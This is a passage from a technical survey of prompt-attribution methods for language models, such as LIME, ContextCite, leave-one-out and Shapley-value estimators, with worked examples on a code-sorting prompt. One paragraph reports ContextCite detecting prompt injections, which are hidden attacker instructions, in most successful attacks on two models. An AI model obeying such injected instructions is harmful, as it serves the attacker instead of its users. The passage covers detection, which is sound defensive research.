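Zhao and Shan's method, ReAGent, fills gaps with words that fit. It explains one generated token at a time and needs only the model's output probabilities. The procedure is a loop:

1. Give every earlier token a random starting score.
2. Pick 30% of those tokens at random and replace them with predictions from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words.
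3. Measure how far the probability of the target token falls.
4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens by an amount that depends on the fall, and lower the scores of the others. If the probability rises instead, do the reverse.
5. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. If the target is still among the model's three most likely next tokens, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

The final scores are the average of three runs. They are all positive and add up to one, so they rank tokens by influence but can't show that a token worked against the output.

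Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, using three sets of English prompts. It beat seven other methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, in 17 of 18 comparisons of average faithfulness. ReAGent was much faster when it replaced tokens with plausible words than with words drawn at random from the vocabulary, averaging 108 to 364 steps per model instead of 3,126 to 4,878. But random words scored better on all six models on one of the two faithfulness measures, which checks whether the output changes when high-scoring tokens are disrupted. Results on the other measure were mixed. These tests therefore support plausible replacement mainly as a way to save time.

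A plausible replacement word also adds its own meaning to the prompt. If RoBERTa replaces "descending" with "ascending", the probability of `reverse=True` falls further than it would if the prompt did not mention an order. An analyst studying programs would also want a filler model trained on code, so that the replacements keep the program valid.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, use replacement on models that return only text. They swap a token for its nearest neighbours (the tokens with the most similar embeddings), sample many answers to each version of the prompt, and test whether the answers differ in meaning by more than chance. This measures how sensitive the model is to small changes of wording, so an essential word can score low if its neighbours mean nearly the same thing.

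### Averaging over every possible token

If any single replacement brings its own meaning, the analyst can use all of them and average the results. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, showed how to do this with nothing but the model's own next-token probabilities. Their score for a prompt token is

score = log [ p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

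The position stays in the prompt, but any token in the vocabulary could fill it. The numerator is easy to read off. The denominator is an average over every candidate token w:

p(response | token unknown) = Σ_w q(w) × p(response | prompt with w in the gap)

The weight q(w) is the probability that w belongs in the gap, given the rest of the prompt. An autoregressive model doesn't supply this number directly, because its prediction for the gap ignores the text that follows. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, fills in the missing part:

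q(w) = p(w | text before) × p(text after | text before, w) / Σ_u p(u | text before) × p(text after | text before, u)

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so the weights add up to one. Every factor is now the probability of some text given the text before it, which the model provides.

Take "sort the list in descending order" again, with an invented vocabulary of three candidates for the gap and the response `return sorted(items, reverse=True)`:

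| Candidate w | p(w given the text before) | p(" order" comes next) | Weight q(w) | p(response) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ascending | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| descending | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| place | 0.5 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.02 |

"Sort the list in place" is a common phrase, so "place" is the most likely candidate until the model reaches "order", which rules it out. The average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.166, and the score for "descending" is log(0.40 / 0.166), or 0.88. Using "ascending" as the only replacement for "descending" would have given log(0.40 / 0.01), or 3.69.

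The real token is always one of the candidates, so the average is at least that token's contribution, q × p(response | prompt), and its score is at most −log q. This limit is 0.92 for "descending", where q is 0.4, and about 0.01 for the final bracket of the five-line function, where q is perhaps 0.99. The method solves the problem of broken syntax because candidates that would break the code get almost no weight.

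The same ceiling lowers the score of any token that is predictable from the rest of the prompt. If the prompt also says "largest first", the weight of "descending" rises towards 1 and its score falls towards zero, even if the model relies on the word, because the score measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt. *Finding Structure in Language Models* describes an opposing view from the theory of causation, in which removing a feature should break its link with the other features, so the replacement should come from an independent distribution. For code, such replacements would bring back the invalid programs.

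A negative score means the response would have been more likely with other tokens in the gap. Shilpika and colleagues found a negative score for "age", the second half of the word "Passage", in a prompt to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that had produced a muddled answer about a space probe. The model's top candidate for the gap was "entence", as in "Sentence". When they changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer.

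This takes a lot of computing because the model must process the prompt and response once for every candidate at every position. With a 50-token prompt and a vocabulary of 200,000, that is ten million passes. Shilpika and colleagues used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. They suggest restricting the sum to the most likely candidates but have not tried this. They compared their method with LIME, ReAGent and three others on six models, using four tests of faithfulness, and it was the best or close to it in most cases. They used only seven short English prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method works on programs.

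### Leave-one-out

Once the units and the removal operation are fixed, the simplest procedure is to remove each unit in turn and put it back before removing the next. This is leave-one-out. The score of unit i is

score_i = log p(response | full prompt) − log p(response | prompt without unit i)

In the sorting example, the scores are 8 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. They add up to 13 instead of the 11 points available because the two points from the interaction between A and B count twice. When two units repeat each other, the total is too low instead, and both units can score near zero. The section on Shapley values covers this case.

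Leave-one-out scores therefore can't serve as shares of a total, but each one does correctly measure how much less likely the response would be if its piece alone were removed. This may be what matters to a programmer editing a prompt.

The procedure needs one pass through the model for the full prompt and one for each unit, which is slow for a long prompt and a large model. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several shortcuts:

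- **Caching.** If the analyst removes the seventh paragraph, the stored results for the first six are still valid, because they don't depend on later text. Reusing them halves the work in theory and made the procedure 1.6 times faster in practice, with practically the same scores.
- **Large units first.** The analyst removes whole paragraphs, keeps the few with the highest scores, and then removes single sentences from a prompt made up of those paragraphs alone. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences, keeping two means 10 passes over the full text and 20 over a fifth of it. That is about a seventh of the work of testing all 100 sentences.
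- **A smaller model.** A small model from the same family scores the large model's response. For Llama 3.1 70B, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter relative had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's own, and those from a 1-billion-parameter one had a correlation of 0.88.
- **Pruning.** The small model discards most of the units, and the large model rescores the rest.

Combinations of these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so that it ran about 30 times faster than generating the response. The shortcuts lose some accuracy, but they still identified the most influential passages better than less compute-intensive methods such as attention weights.

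Starting with large units works only if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues checked this on a question-answering dataset and found a correlation of 0.97. In that kind of task, a few sentences usually contain the answer and the rest hardly matter, so there are few interactions between sentences. A program has many more interactions between lines, since a line that uses a variable depends on the line that defines it. Repetition can also cause mistakes. If two functions in a prompt show the same pattern, removing either one alone may change nothing, and the procedure would discard both without scoring their individual lines.

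## Fitting a simple local model: LIME and its successors

Leave-one-out removes one unit at a time, so it can't measure how a unit's effect changes when other parts of the prompt are also missing. LIME removes random combinations of units and fits a weighted sum to the model's scores. Researchers call this sum a surrogate model because it stands in for the real one.

### The procedure

LIME needs a target score f and a list of M units, and then works as follows:

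1. Draw N random patterns of 1s and 0s, one digit for each unit, where 1 means present and 0 means absent.
2. Build the input for each pattern z and run the model on it to get f(z).
3. Give each pattern a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the pattern is to the full input.
4. Fit a weighted sum g to the results, allowing only a few units to have a coefficient other than zero.
5. Read off the coefficients, which are the attribution scores.

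Ribeiro and colleagues write step 4 as a minimisation. LIME looks for the g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M and π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

The first term sums the surrogate's squared errors, giving the most weight to errors near the full input. D(z) is the distance between the pattern z and the full input, and the kernel width σ sets how fast the weights fall with distance. The second term, Ω(g), penalises complicated explanations. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K units exactly takes too long, so LIME picks them with LASSO, a regression method that penalises the size of the coefficients and so pushes small ones to exactly zero. LIME then refits the coefficients of the chosen units without that penalty.

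Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples per explanation. Each explanation took under three seconds for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for an image network.

### The sorting example, and what the kernel width does

The sorting instruction has only eight combinations of A ("sort the list"), B ("in descending order") and C ("return a copy"), so we can use all of them and there is no sampling error. With equal weights, the best fit is

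g = −12.5 + 7A + 3B + C

For the full instruction, this predicts −1.5, while the true value is −1. The fit is off by half a point on every row of the table because a plain sum has no term for the interaction between A and B. If we allowed only two non-zero coefficients, those for A and B would stay at 7 and 3, C would drop out, and the intercept would rise to −12.

Now suppose each removed unit halves a combination's weight, so the full instruction counts 1, each pair ½, each single unit ¼ and the empty instruction ⅛. The scores become 7.33, 3.33 and 1, with an intercept of −12.89. Steeper weighting continues the trend:

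| Weight multiplied, per removed unit, by | A | B | C | Intercept | Prediction for the full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 7 | 3 | 1 | −12.5 | −1.5 |
| 1/2 | 7.33 | 3.33 | 1 | −12.89 | −1.22 |
| 1/10 | 7.82 | 3.82 | 1 | −13.65 | −1.02 |
| 1/100 | 7.98 | 3.98 | 1 | −13.96 | −1.00 |
| limit | 8 | 4 | 1 | −14 | −1 |

A adds six points when B is absent and eight when B is present. With equal weights, samples with B carry half the total weight, so A gets the average, 7. If each removed unit halves a sample's weight, samples with B carry two thirds of the total, and A gets ⅓ × 6 + ⅔ × 8 = 7.33. As the weights get steeper, A's score approaches 8, which is its leave-one-out score. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) proved in *GLIME* that, in general, this kind of weighting gives the same answer as unweighted samples that include each unit with a fixed probability.

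The right kernel width therefore depends on what the user wants to know. A programmer who wants to cut one phrase from a finished prompt can use a narrow kernel, or just leave-one-out. One who plans to rewrite most of the prompt needs a wide kernel, because it measures a phrase's effect when much of the rest is missing.

Software usually sets the kernel width by default. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes LIME's standard code for text, in which the weight depends on the fraction of distinct words removed. The default kernel is wide. By the paper's formula, a text keeps a weight of about 0.5 after losing half its distinct words and about 0.02 after losing 90% of them. Mardaoui and Garreau found no principled reason for this default, and showed a restaurant review in which the word "came" had a negative score with a narrower kernel and a positive one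 with the default. *Green LIME* (2025) still described the choice of width as a matter of debate.

Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that LIME finds the right words on simple models. If a classifier only detects whether one word is present, that word scores 1 and every other word scores 0, given enough samples. They further proved that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. The log-probability of a line of code is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so with plain least squares and the same samples, the scores for the line equal the sum of the scores for its tokens.

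### What has to change for generated text

LIME was built for classifiers, and three of its habits don't suit a model that writes.

The surrogate has to predict a number, but a generated answer is text. If the model's probabilities are available, the analyst can rescore the original answer for each changed prompt, as in the sorting example. Otherwise, the analyst has to let the model write a new answer each time and measure how similar it is to the original. The two methods can give different results, since a changed prompt can make the original answer much less likely without changing what the model writes.

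LIME's standard text code treats a document as a collection of distinct words and removes every copy of a word together. In a program, that would delete every `total` at once. The analyst may want to know which `total` mattered, so each unit in a prompt needs to be identified by its position.

Finally, 5,000 runs of a large language model are too many for one explanation. Two methods from 2024, MExGen and ContextCite, greatly reduce that number in different ways.

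### MExGen: stay close to the full prompt

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced MExGen, a framework that works with several attribution methods. It uses a function called a scalariser to turn the model's output into a number. One scalariser computes the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens. The others need only text and compare the new answer with the original. One of these uses BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by the similarity of their embeddings.

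MExGen starts with large units, as Liu and colleagues do, and splits only the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words. Its version of LIME, called C-LIME, makes ten model calls per unit and usually removes at most three units at a time. A prompt of 20 sentences would take 200 calls. Splitting three of them into five phrases each would give 32 units and take another 320 calls. With the three-unit limit, each of the first 200 calls keeps at least 17 of the 20 sentences, so C-LIME's scores lie towards the leave-one-out end of the table above.

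Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on news summaries (the XSUM and CNN/DM datasets) and on questions about a paragraph (SQuAD). They removed the highest-scoring parts of the input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how far the output score fell. Higher numbers in this table mean that a method found more influential text:

| Data and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
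|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

L-SHAP, which also runs inside MExGen, is based on Shapley values and takes little compute. PartitionSHAP is the default method for text in the SHAP software. The MExGen paper reports that C-LIME "consistently outperforms" the other methods, but L-SHAP beat it in one row of the results and tied with it in another. C-LIME's lead over PartitionSHAP is clear with DistilBart and small elsewhere. The summarisation results rest on 100 examples per dataset.

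On the summaries, BERTScore gave the rankings closest to those from log-probabilities of any text-only scalariser, so it is a reasonable substitute when a company's interface returns only text. This may not hold for code, because a similarity measure would score `if p > 50` and `if p >= 50` as almost identical even though they behave differently.

In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, more participants thought that BERTScore explanations reflected how the model had produced a summary than thought log-probability explanations did. They also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, but not significantly above PartitionSHAP. Because participants had no way to check what had driven the model, these ratings measure how convincing an explanation looks.

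### ContextCite: remove half the prompt

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) keeps or drops each sentence of the supplied text with equal probability, so a typical sample is missing about half of them, and it weights all samples equally. For each sample, it recomputes the probability p of the original response. It then fits a LASSO model to the logit of p, which is log(p / (1 − p)). The logit can take any value, whereas a linear fit to p itself could predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

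For a long response, p is tiny, so the logit is almost the same as the log-probability. The difference is small even for the short line in the sorting example, where fitting the logit to all eight combinations, before any LASSO penalty, gives 7.15, 3.15 and 1.08 instead of 7, 3 and 1.

ContextCite can work with fewer samples than the source text has sentences. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 samples were enough for 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't find 98 coefficients from 32 results, but LASSO can if nearly all are zero. In theory, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to k × log(d), where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. Going from 98 sentences to 980 therefore requires only 50% more samples, while doubling the number of relevant sentences requires twice as many.

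Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of two question-answering datasets and one news summarisation dataset. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the response's log-probability fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effect of random removals. With 32 samples, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out, and up to 256 samples could improve it further. When only one sentence is removed, no method can beat leave-one-out, which by definition finds the most damaging single removal. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B gave similar results.

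They put the compute required at 32 times that of generating the response, although the runs can be done in parallel and reused for every sentence of the response.

ContextCite also detected prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the model's input. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, the hidden instruction got the highest score. The rates on Phi-3-mini were 90% for handwritten attacks and 85% for machine-optimised ones, from about 20 cases each. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite scored a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire above the injected text. The model still refused when the researchers removed the injection, so the score was probably right.

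### Work since 2024

Later work has mostly found limits to random sampling in long prompts. *TracLLM* (2025), a framework for tracing outputs to passages in long inputs, treats ContextCite as LIME with equal weights and finds both sub-optimal for this task. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations between users and AI agents. The conversations had a median of 77 sentences, but each explanation used only 64 samples, so the result depended on LASSO's assumption that few sentences matter. Each explanation also took 64 passes through the model, while methods based on attention weights needed one.

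Other researchers have tried to choose samples better. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) use the results so far to pick each new combination of passages, concentrating on those that look influential. On question-answering data, their method produced equal or better attributions with up to 30% fewer model calls. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls are enough to approximate all leave-one-out scores at once with a guarantee, assuming the model's behaviour is stable. For models that return only text, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate with an energy-based one and tests it on models including GPT-4o-Mini.

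A more basic objection is that a linear approximation designed for classifiers misses the structure of step-by-step generation. Nguyen attributes this argument to HETA, a 2026 method discussed in a later section.

### How the fit goes wrong, and how to notice

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same prompt can disagree. Suppose an analyst can afford only four of the eight combinations in the sorting example:

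| Combinations sampled | A | B | C | Intercept | Errors on the four unused combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A; B; C; all three | 7 | 3 | 2 | −13 | 1 point each |
| none; A; A and B; all three | 6 | 4 | 1 | −12 | 0, 0, 2 and 2 points |

Each surrogate fits its own four samples perfectly, because four results exactly determine three coefficients and an intercept. Yet the first surrogate doubles C's score, and the two give different scores for A and B. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the surrogate's accuracy on its samples and showing it to the user, but here that accuracy would be perfect both times. Comparing the two runs reveals the problem, and so does testing either surrogate on combinations that were not used to fit it.

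A narrow kernel increases sampling error. If an image has 20 regions and each is present with probability one half, only about one sample in 50,000 has at most one region missing. With the default width for images, each missing region divides a sample's weight by nearly nine million, so almost every sample has negligible weight. Tan and colleagues ran LIME on images with different random seeds and measured the overlap between the lists of 20 top-scoring regions, dividing the number of regions on both lists by the number on at least one. At the default width, the overlap was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, and the surrogate explained almost none of the variation in the model's output. When they instead used the kernel to choose the samples, drawing mostly near-complete images, 200 to 400 samples gave stable results.

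Repeating the run with different seeds is an easy first test of stability. If the top units change with the seed, the analyst needs more samples, fewer units or a better sampling scheme. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey of LIME variants, *Which LIME should I trust?*, that such fixes interact. For example, a more stable explanation may take longer to compute.

Stable scores can still be wrong if no weighted sum fits the model. Suppose two phrases, "in descending order" and "largest first", mean the same thing, and the output's score falls by eight points only when both are deleted. If the fit weights every combination of deletions equally, each phrase gets four points, which is a fair description. With ten such phrases, each would get 0.016 points, although deleting all ten would still lower the output's score by eight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite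 to fail in this way when many sentences carry the same information.

Code also has the opposite problem, because its parts often work only together. Suppose a prompt contains a ten-line function that helps the model only if all ten lines are intact. If each line is kept with probability one half, the whole function appears in one sample out of 1,024 on average. ContextCite's 32 samples would all miss it with 97% probability, and every line would then score zero. C-LIME removes at most three units per sample, so the intact function would appear often. An analyst could also solve the problem for both methods by treating the function as a single unit.

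Neither MExGen nor ContextCite was tested on programs. In the closest test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to score single words instead of sentences. It still matched or beat the other methods, but its scores predicted the effects of random removals less well. They suggest this is because an answer depends on more words than sentences, and because words depend more strongly on one another. Both reasons also apply to tokens and lines of code.

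Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend checking the fit by setting aside a few samples, predicting their scores with the surrogate and comparing the predicted order with the real one. The size of the errors is worth checking too, because a surrogate can get the order right and still be wrong about how much a unit matters. The test samples should also resemble the prompts the analyst cares about. A surrogate fitted to half-empty prompts may predict other half-empty prompts well and the full one badly, so the analyst should also compare the predicted and real scores for the full prompt, as with −1.5 and −1 above. In the ten-line example, the error would probably show up only on the full prompt, because held-out samples would contain the intact function no more often than the original 32 did.

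## Sharing credit with Shapley values

In the sorting example, the full instruction raises the line's log-probability by exactly 11 points, but LIME's scores add up to between 11 and 13, depending on the kernel width. Shapley values always add up to the exact change.

### The calculation

Start with no units and add them one at a time, giving each unit credit for the change in the score when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so we go through all six orders:

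| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **7** | **3** | **1** |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 11, as every row does. The two points from the interaction between A and B go to whichever of them comes later in the order. Each comes later in half the orders, so each gets one point on average.

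For M units, the general formula for unit i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of units that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i, and the second is what i adds to S. *MeClear* (2026), a paper on clearing the memories of AI agents, explains that the units before i can come in |S|! orders and those after it in (M − |S| − 1)! orders, which gives |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! of the M! possible orders. For A, the sum is ⅓ × 6 + ⅙ × 8 + ⅙ × 6 + ⅓ × 8 = 7.

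LIME with equal weights also gave 7, 3 and 1, but it matches the Shapley values here only because no interaction involves more than two units. In the earlier example, where six points appear only when three tokens are all present, Shapley values gave each token two points. An equal-weight fit would give each token 1.5, for a total of 4.5 instead of six. Game theorists call these equal-weight scores Banzhaf values.

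### The four conditions

Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions, often called axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference between the full input and the empty one. This is completeness under another name.
- **Symmetry:** two units that add the same amount to every set of other units get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a unit that never changes the target score gets zero.
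- **Linearity:** if the target score is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. A unit's Shapley value for a function's log-probability is therefore the sum of its values for the tokens.

Dropping a condition allows other methods. Leave-one-out meets every condition except efficiency, and using a single fixed order meets all but symmetry. For example, the order A, B, C gives credits of 6, 4 and 1, which have the right total, but it favours B because B comes after A.

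Lundberg and Lee stated their version of the theorem without a symmetry condition, believing that symmetry followed from their other conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that it does not. Their counterexample is the product of three inputs that all equal 1. Adding the inputs in a fixed order gives the last one all the credit and the other two none, yet this method meets all of Lundberg and Lee's conditions.

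Efficiency is the most disputed condition. In *Data Banzhaf*, a paper on valuing training data, Wang and Jia (2022) point out that many applications use only the ranking of the scores, which stays the same if we double every score. A developer looking for the most influential line in a prompt may not need the scores to add up to the correct total either.

### Two mentions of the same fact

Prompts for code often repeat information. Suppose a docstring and a comment both say that prices are in cents, and either one alone raises the score of the model's line by one point. Having both raises it no further.

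Leave-one-out gives both mentions zero credit, because removing either one alone changes nothing. Shapley values average over the orders in which the mentions can be added. Whichever mention is added first gets all the credit, and each is first in half of the orders, so each gets one half.

Both answers are useful. A programmer who wants to shorten the prompt learns from leave-one-out that either mention can go, but would lose the fact by deleting both. A developer who wants to know where the model got the idea of cents needs the Shapley values, which point to both places. The Shapley values alone do not reveal that the mentions are redundant, though, since three different situations produce the same pair of scores:

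| How the two mentions work | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| either one is enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| each adds half a point | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| they work only together | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

Computing both kinds of score tells the three apart, at little extra cost.

Repetition also dilutes the scores. In the earlier case of ten equivalent phrases together worth eight points, an equal-weight fit gave each phrase 0.016 points. Shapley values give each 0.8, which adds up to the correct total, but a phrase worth one point that appears once would still rank above each of the ten. Scoring the repeated phrases as a single unit avoids this.

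### Estimating the values

The exact calculation requires scoring every combination of units, so grouping tokens into larger units reduces the computation most. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), which introduced FeatureSHAP, gives the example of grouping 200 tokens into eight features, which leaves 256 combinations. With more than about a dozen units, the analyst has to sample combinations instead of scoring them all.

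Permutation sampling draws some orders at random and averages their rows. Once the analyst knows the scores of the empty and full prompts, an order of M units takes at most M − 1 more model calls. Even a single order gives the right total, because each step starts from the score where the last one ended, so sampling error affects only how that total is divided among the units.

Pairing each order with its reverse improves the estimate. The order A, B, C gives A, B and C credits of 6, 4 and 1, and the reverse order gives them 8, 2 and 1, respectively. The averages are the exact Shapley values, 7, 3 and 1. Averaging the two orders is exact whenever interactions involve at most two units. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses a related symmetry. It fits only the part of the value function that changes sign when the present and absent units swap places, since the rest has no effect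 on Shapley values.

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, tested permutation sampling on artificial games small enough to calculate exact Shapley values. With 128 sampled orders, the average error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the true ranking was above 0.89 in all three games. For a prompt with 20 units, 128 orders would take up to 2,432 model calls, plus two for the empty and full prompts.

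KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets the same values from a regression. It fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but with no penalty on the coefficients and with this weight for a combination z that contains |z| units:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) × |z| × (M − |z|) ]

C(M, |z|) is the number of combinations of size |z|. With three units, the weight is 2 / (3 × 1 × 2) = ⅓ for a single unit and 2 / (3 × 2 × 1) = ⅓ for a pair. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full instructions, so their weights are infinite and the fit has to match both exactly. In the sorting example, this sets the intercept at −12 and the sum of the scores at 11.

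The other six combinations then give two measurements of each unit. Adding A to the empty instruction raises the score by 6 points, and removing A from the full instruction lowers it by 8, so A gets 7 as the best compromise. B's measurements are 2 and 4, so B gets 3. Both of C's are 1, so C gets 1.

With more units, the weights are very uneven. For 20 units, each combination of one or 19 units has a weight of 0.05, and each combination of ten has a weight of about one millionth. In practice, KernelSHAP samples combinations and favours very small and very large ones, where a single unit's effect is easiest to see, as *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model calls than permutation sampling for similar accuracy.

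Small combinations are a weakness when the input is a prompt. The model may receive only "return a copy", which no programmer would send as a complete request, and its output for that fragment strongly affects the scores. C-LIME avoids such inputs by removing at most three units at a time.

Newer estimators still need many evaluations for high accuracy. *ShapleyOG* (2026) compares several on film reviews with 14 features, at budgets including 4,096 and 8,192 evaluations. A budget of 8,192 covers half of the 16,384 possible feature combinations.

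### Different meanings of "absent"

The theorem establishes that only one set of scores meets the four conditions for a given value function. Sundararajan and Najmi object that researchers construct this function in different ways, each with its own Shapley values, so the theorem can't justify choosing one way over the others.

In the sorting example, removing B has so far meant deleting "in descending order". If the analyst instead replaces it with "in ascending order", the new phrase next to "sort the list" makes `reverse=True` less likely. The score for A falls from −6 to −8, and the score for A and C together falls from −5 to −7. If the other scores stay the same, the Shapley values become 6, 4 and 1 instead of 7, 3 and 1. Both sets of values meet all four conditions and add up to 11.

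Sundararajan and Najmi compare two main ways to handle absent features. One gives each absent feature a fixed baseline value. The other averages the model's output over values that are likely given the features still present. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in this second way, although their algorithms usually simplify the calculation by treating features as independent.

The second approach can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Suppose a model ignores the comment `# prices in cents` but relies on the variable name `price_cents`. When the analyst removes the name and fills the gap with likely names, the comment makes `price_cents` a likely choice, so the comment gets part of the credit.

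Sundararajan and Najmi studied a linear model of diabetes progression that gave no weight to seven of its ten inputs. The averaging approach still gave all seven non-zero scores, while using a fixed baseline gave them all zero. They therefore recommend the fixed-baseline method, Baseline Shapley, and prove that it is the only method to meet a longer list of conditions on the model itself. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies Baseline Shapley to language models' predictions from financial text.

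For code, a fixed baseline can produce the kind of broken program described earlier, so an analyst has to choose between inputs the model can handle normally and a guarantee that units the model ignores get zero credit.

### Versions for generated text

Three methods adapt Shapley values to text generation. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) applies them to questions about long documents. The model writes a new answer each time some words are removed from the prompt, and the method treats the prompt's words as voters and the possible answers as candidates. A word gets credit for an answer when adding it raises that answer's probability. Decreases count as zero, so the scores can't show that a word made an answer less likely, and they need not add up to the total change in probability.

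Like MExGen, TextGenSHAP starts with large units, here whole passages, and splits only the highest-scoring ones. Reduced prompts often lead to an answer the model has already given, so TextGenSHAP also saves generation time by checking all earlier answers in one pass and generating a new one only if none fits.

With 100 sampled orders and ten documents, ordinary permutation sampling took 12 to 20 hours per question on one A100 GPU, and TextGenSHAP took about an hour or less. With ten orders, TextGenSHAP cut the time for the larger model, T5-XXL, from about two hours to five minutes.

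Enouen and colleagues then used the scores to reorder search results. On one dataset, a measure of how early the relevant passages appeared rose from 84.2 to 88.5, but attention weights, which take much less compute, reached 88.4. On a second dataset, the measure fell from 80.2 to 77.3. They blame sparse relevance labels, and the measure improved when they added labels generated by a model.

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses grammar to reduce the number of combinations. A parser arranges the sentence as a tree, usually with the main verb at the top. The method uses only combinations that fill the tree from the top down, with all the words on the upper levels and any selection from the next. In a balanced tree with L levels, the work for n words falls from about n × 2ⁿ steps to about n × L × 2^(n/L). For 12 words on four levels, that is 384 steps instead of 49,152.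 Unlike standard Shapley values, the resulting scores do not add up to the total.

Amara and colleagues tested the method by keeping the top-scoring half of a sentence's words and measuring how much the probabilities of the ten likeliest next tokens changed. Lower numbers are better. These are the results on one of three datasets:

| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.711 | 0.572 |
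| LIME | 0.689 | 0.590 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.760 | 0.257 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.786 | 0.283 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.638 | 0.350 |

SyntaxShap did best on Mistral, but leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values beat it on GPT-2. Both of those methods did worse than random scores on Mistral, which suggests something in the set-up did not suit them, so SyntaxShap's lead is weak evidence that it is the better method. The test sentences had at most 15 tokens, and Amara and colleagues discarded every sentence with punctuation, including brackets, colons and equals signs, which would have excluded almost every line of code.

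Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, need only the text of the model's answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Build the prompts that lack exactly one token, plus a random sample of other combinations.
2. Let the model answer each one.
3. Measure how similar each answer is to the original, by comparing word counts that give rare words more weight (TF-IDF).
4. For each token, subtract the average similarity without it from the average similarity with it.

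Applied to all combinations, step 4 gives Banzhaf values, not the Shapley values that the method's name suggests. The two differ once interactions involve three or more tokens. With few samples, the scores can also mislead. If we apply step 4 to the log-probabilities in the sorting example and use only the three prompts that lack one unit, A gets 5.5, B gets −0.5 and C gets −5. The ranking matches leave-one-out, but C has a large negative score even though it raises the log-probability by one point in every combination. With only these prompts, the scores always add up to zero, so a negative score means only that a unit matters less than average.

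Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. On average, the real words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.019 when they asked a language model to rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show almost no gap, so much of TokenSHAP's gap may be noise. TokenSHAP's similarity measure also ignores word order, so it can treat two programs as identical when they contain the same words in a different order.

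### When the same prompt gives different answers

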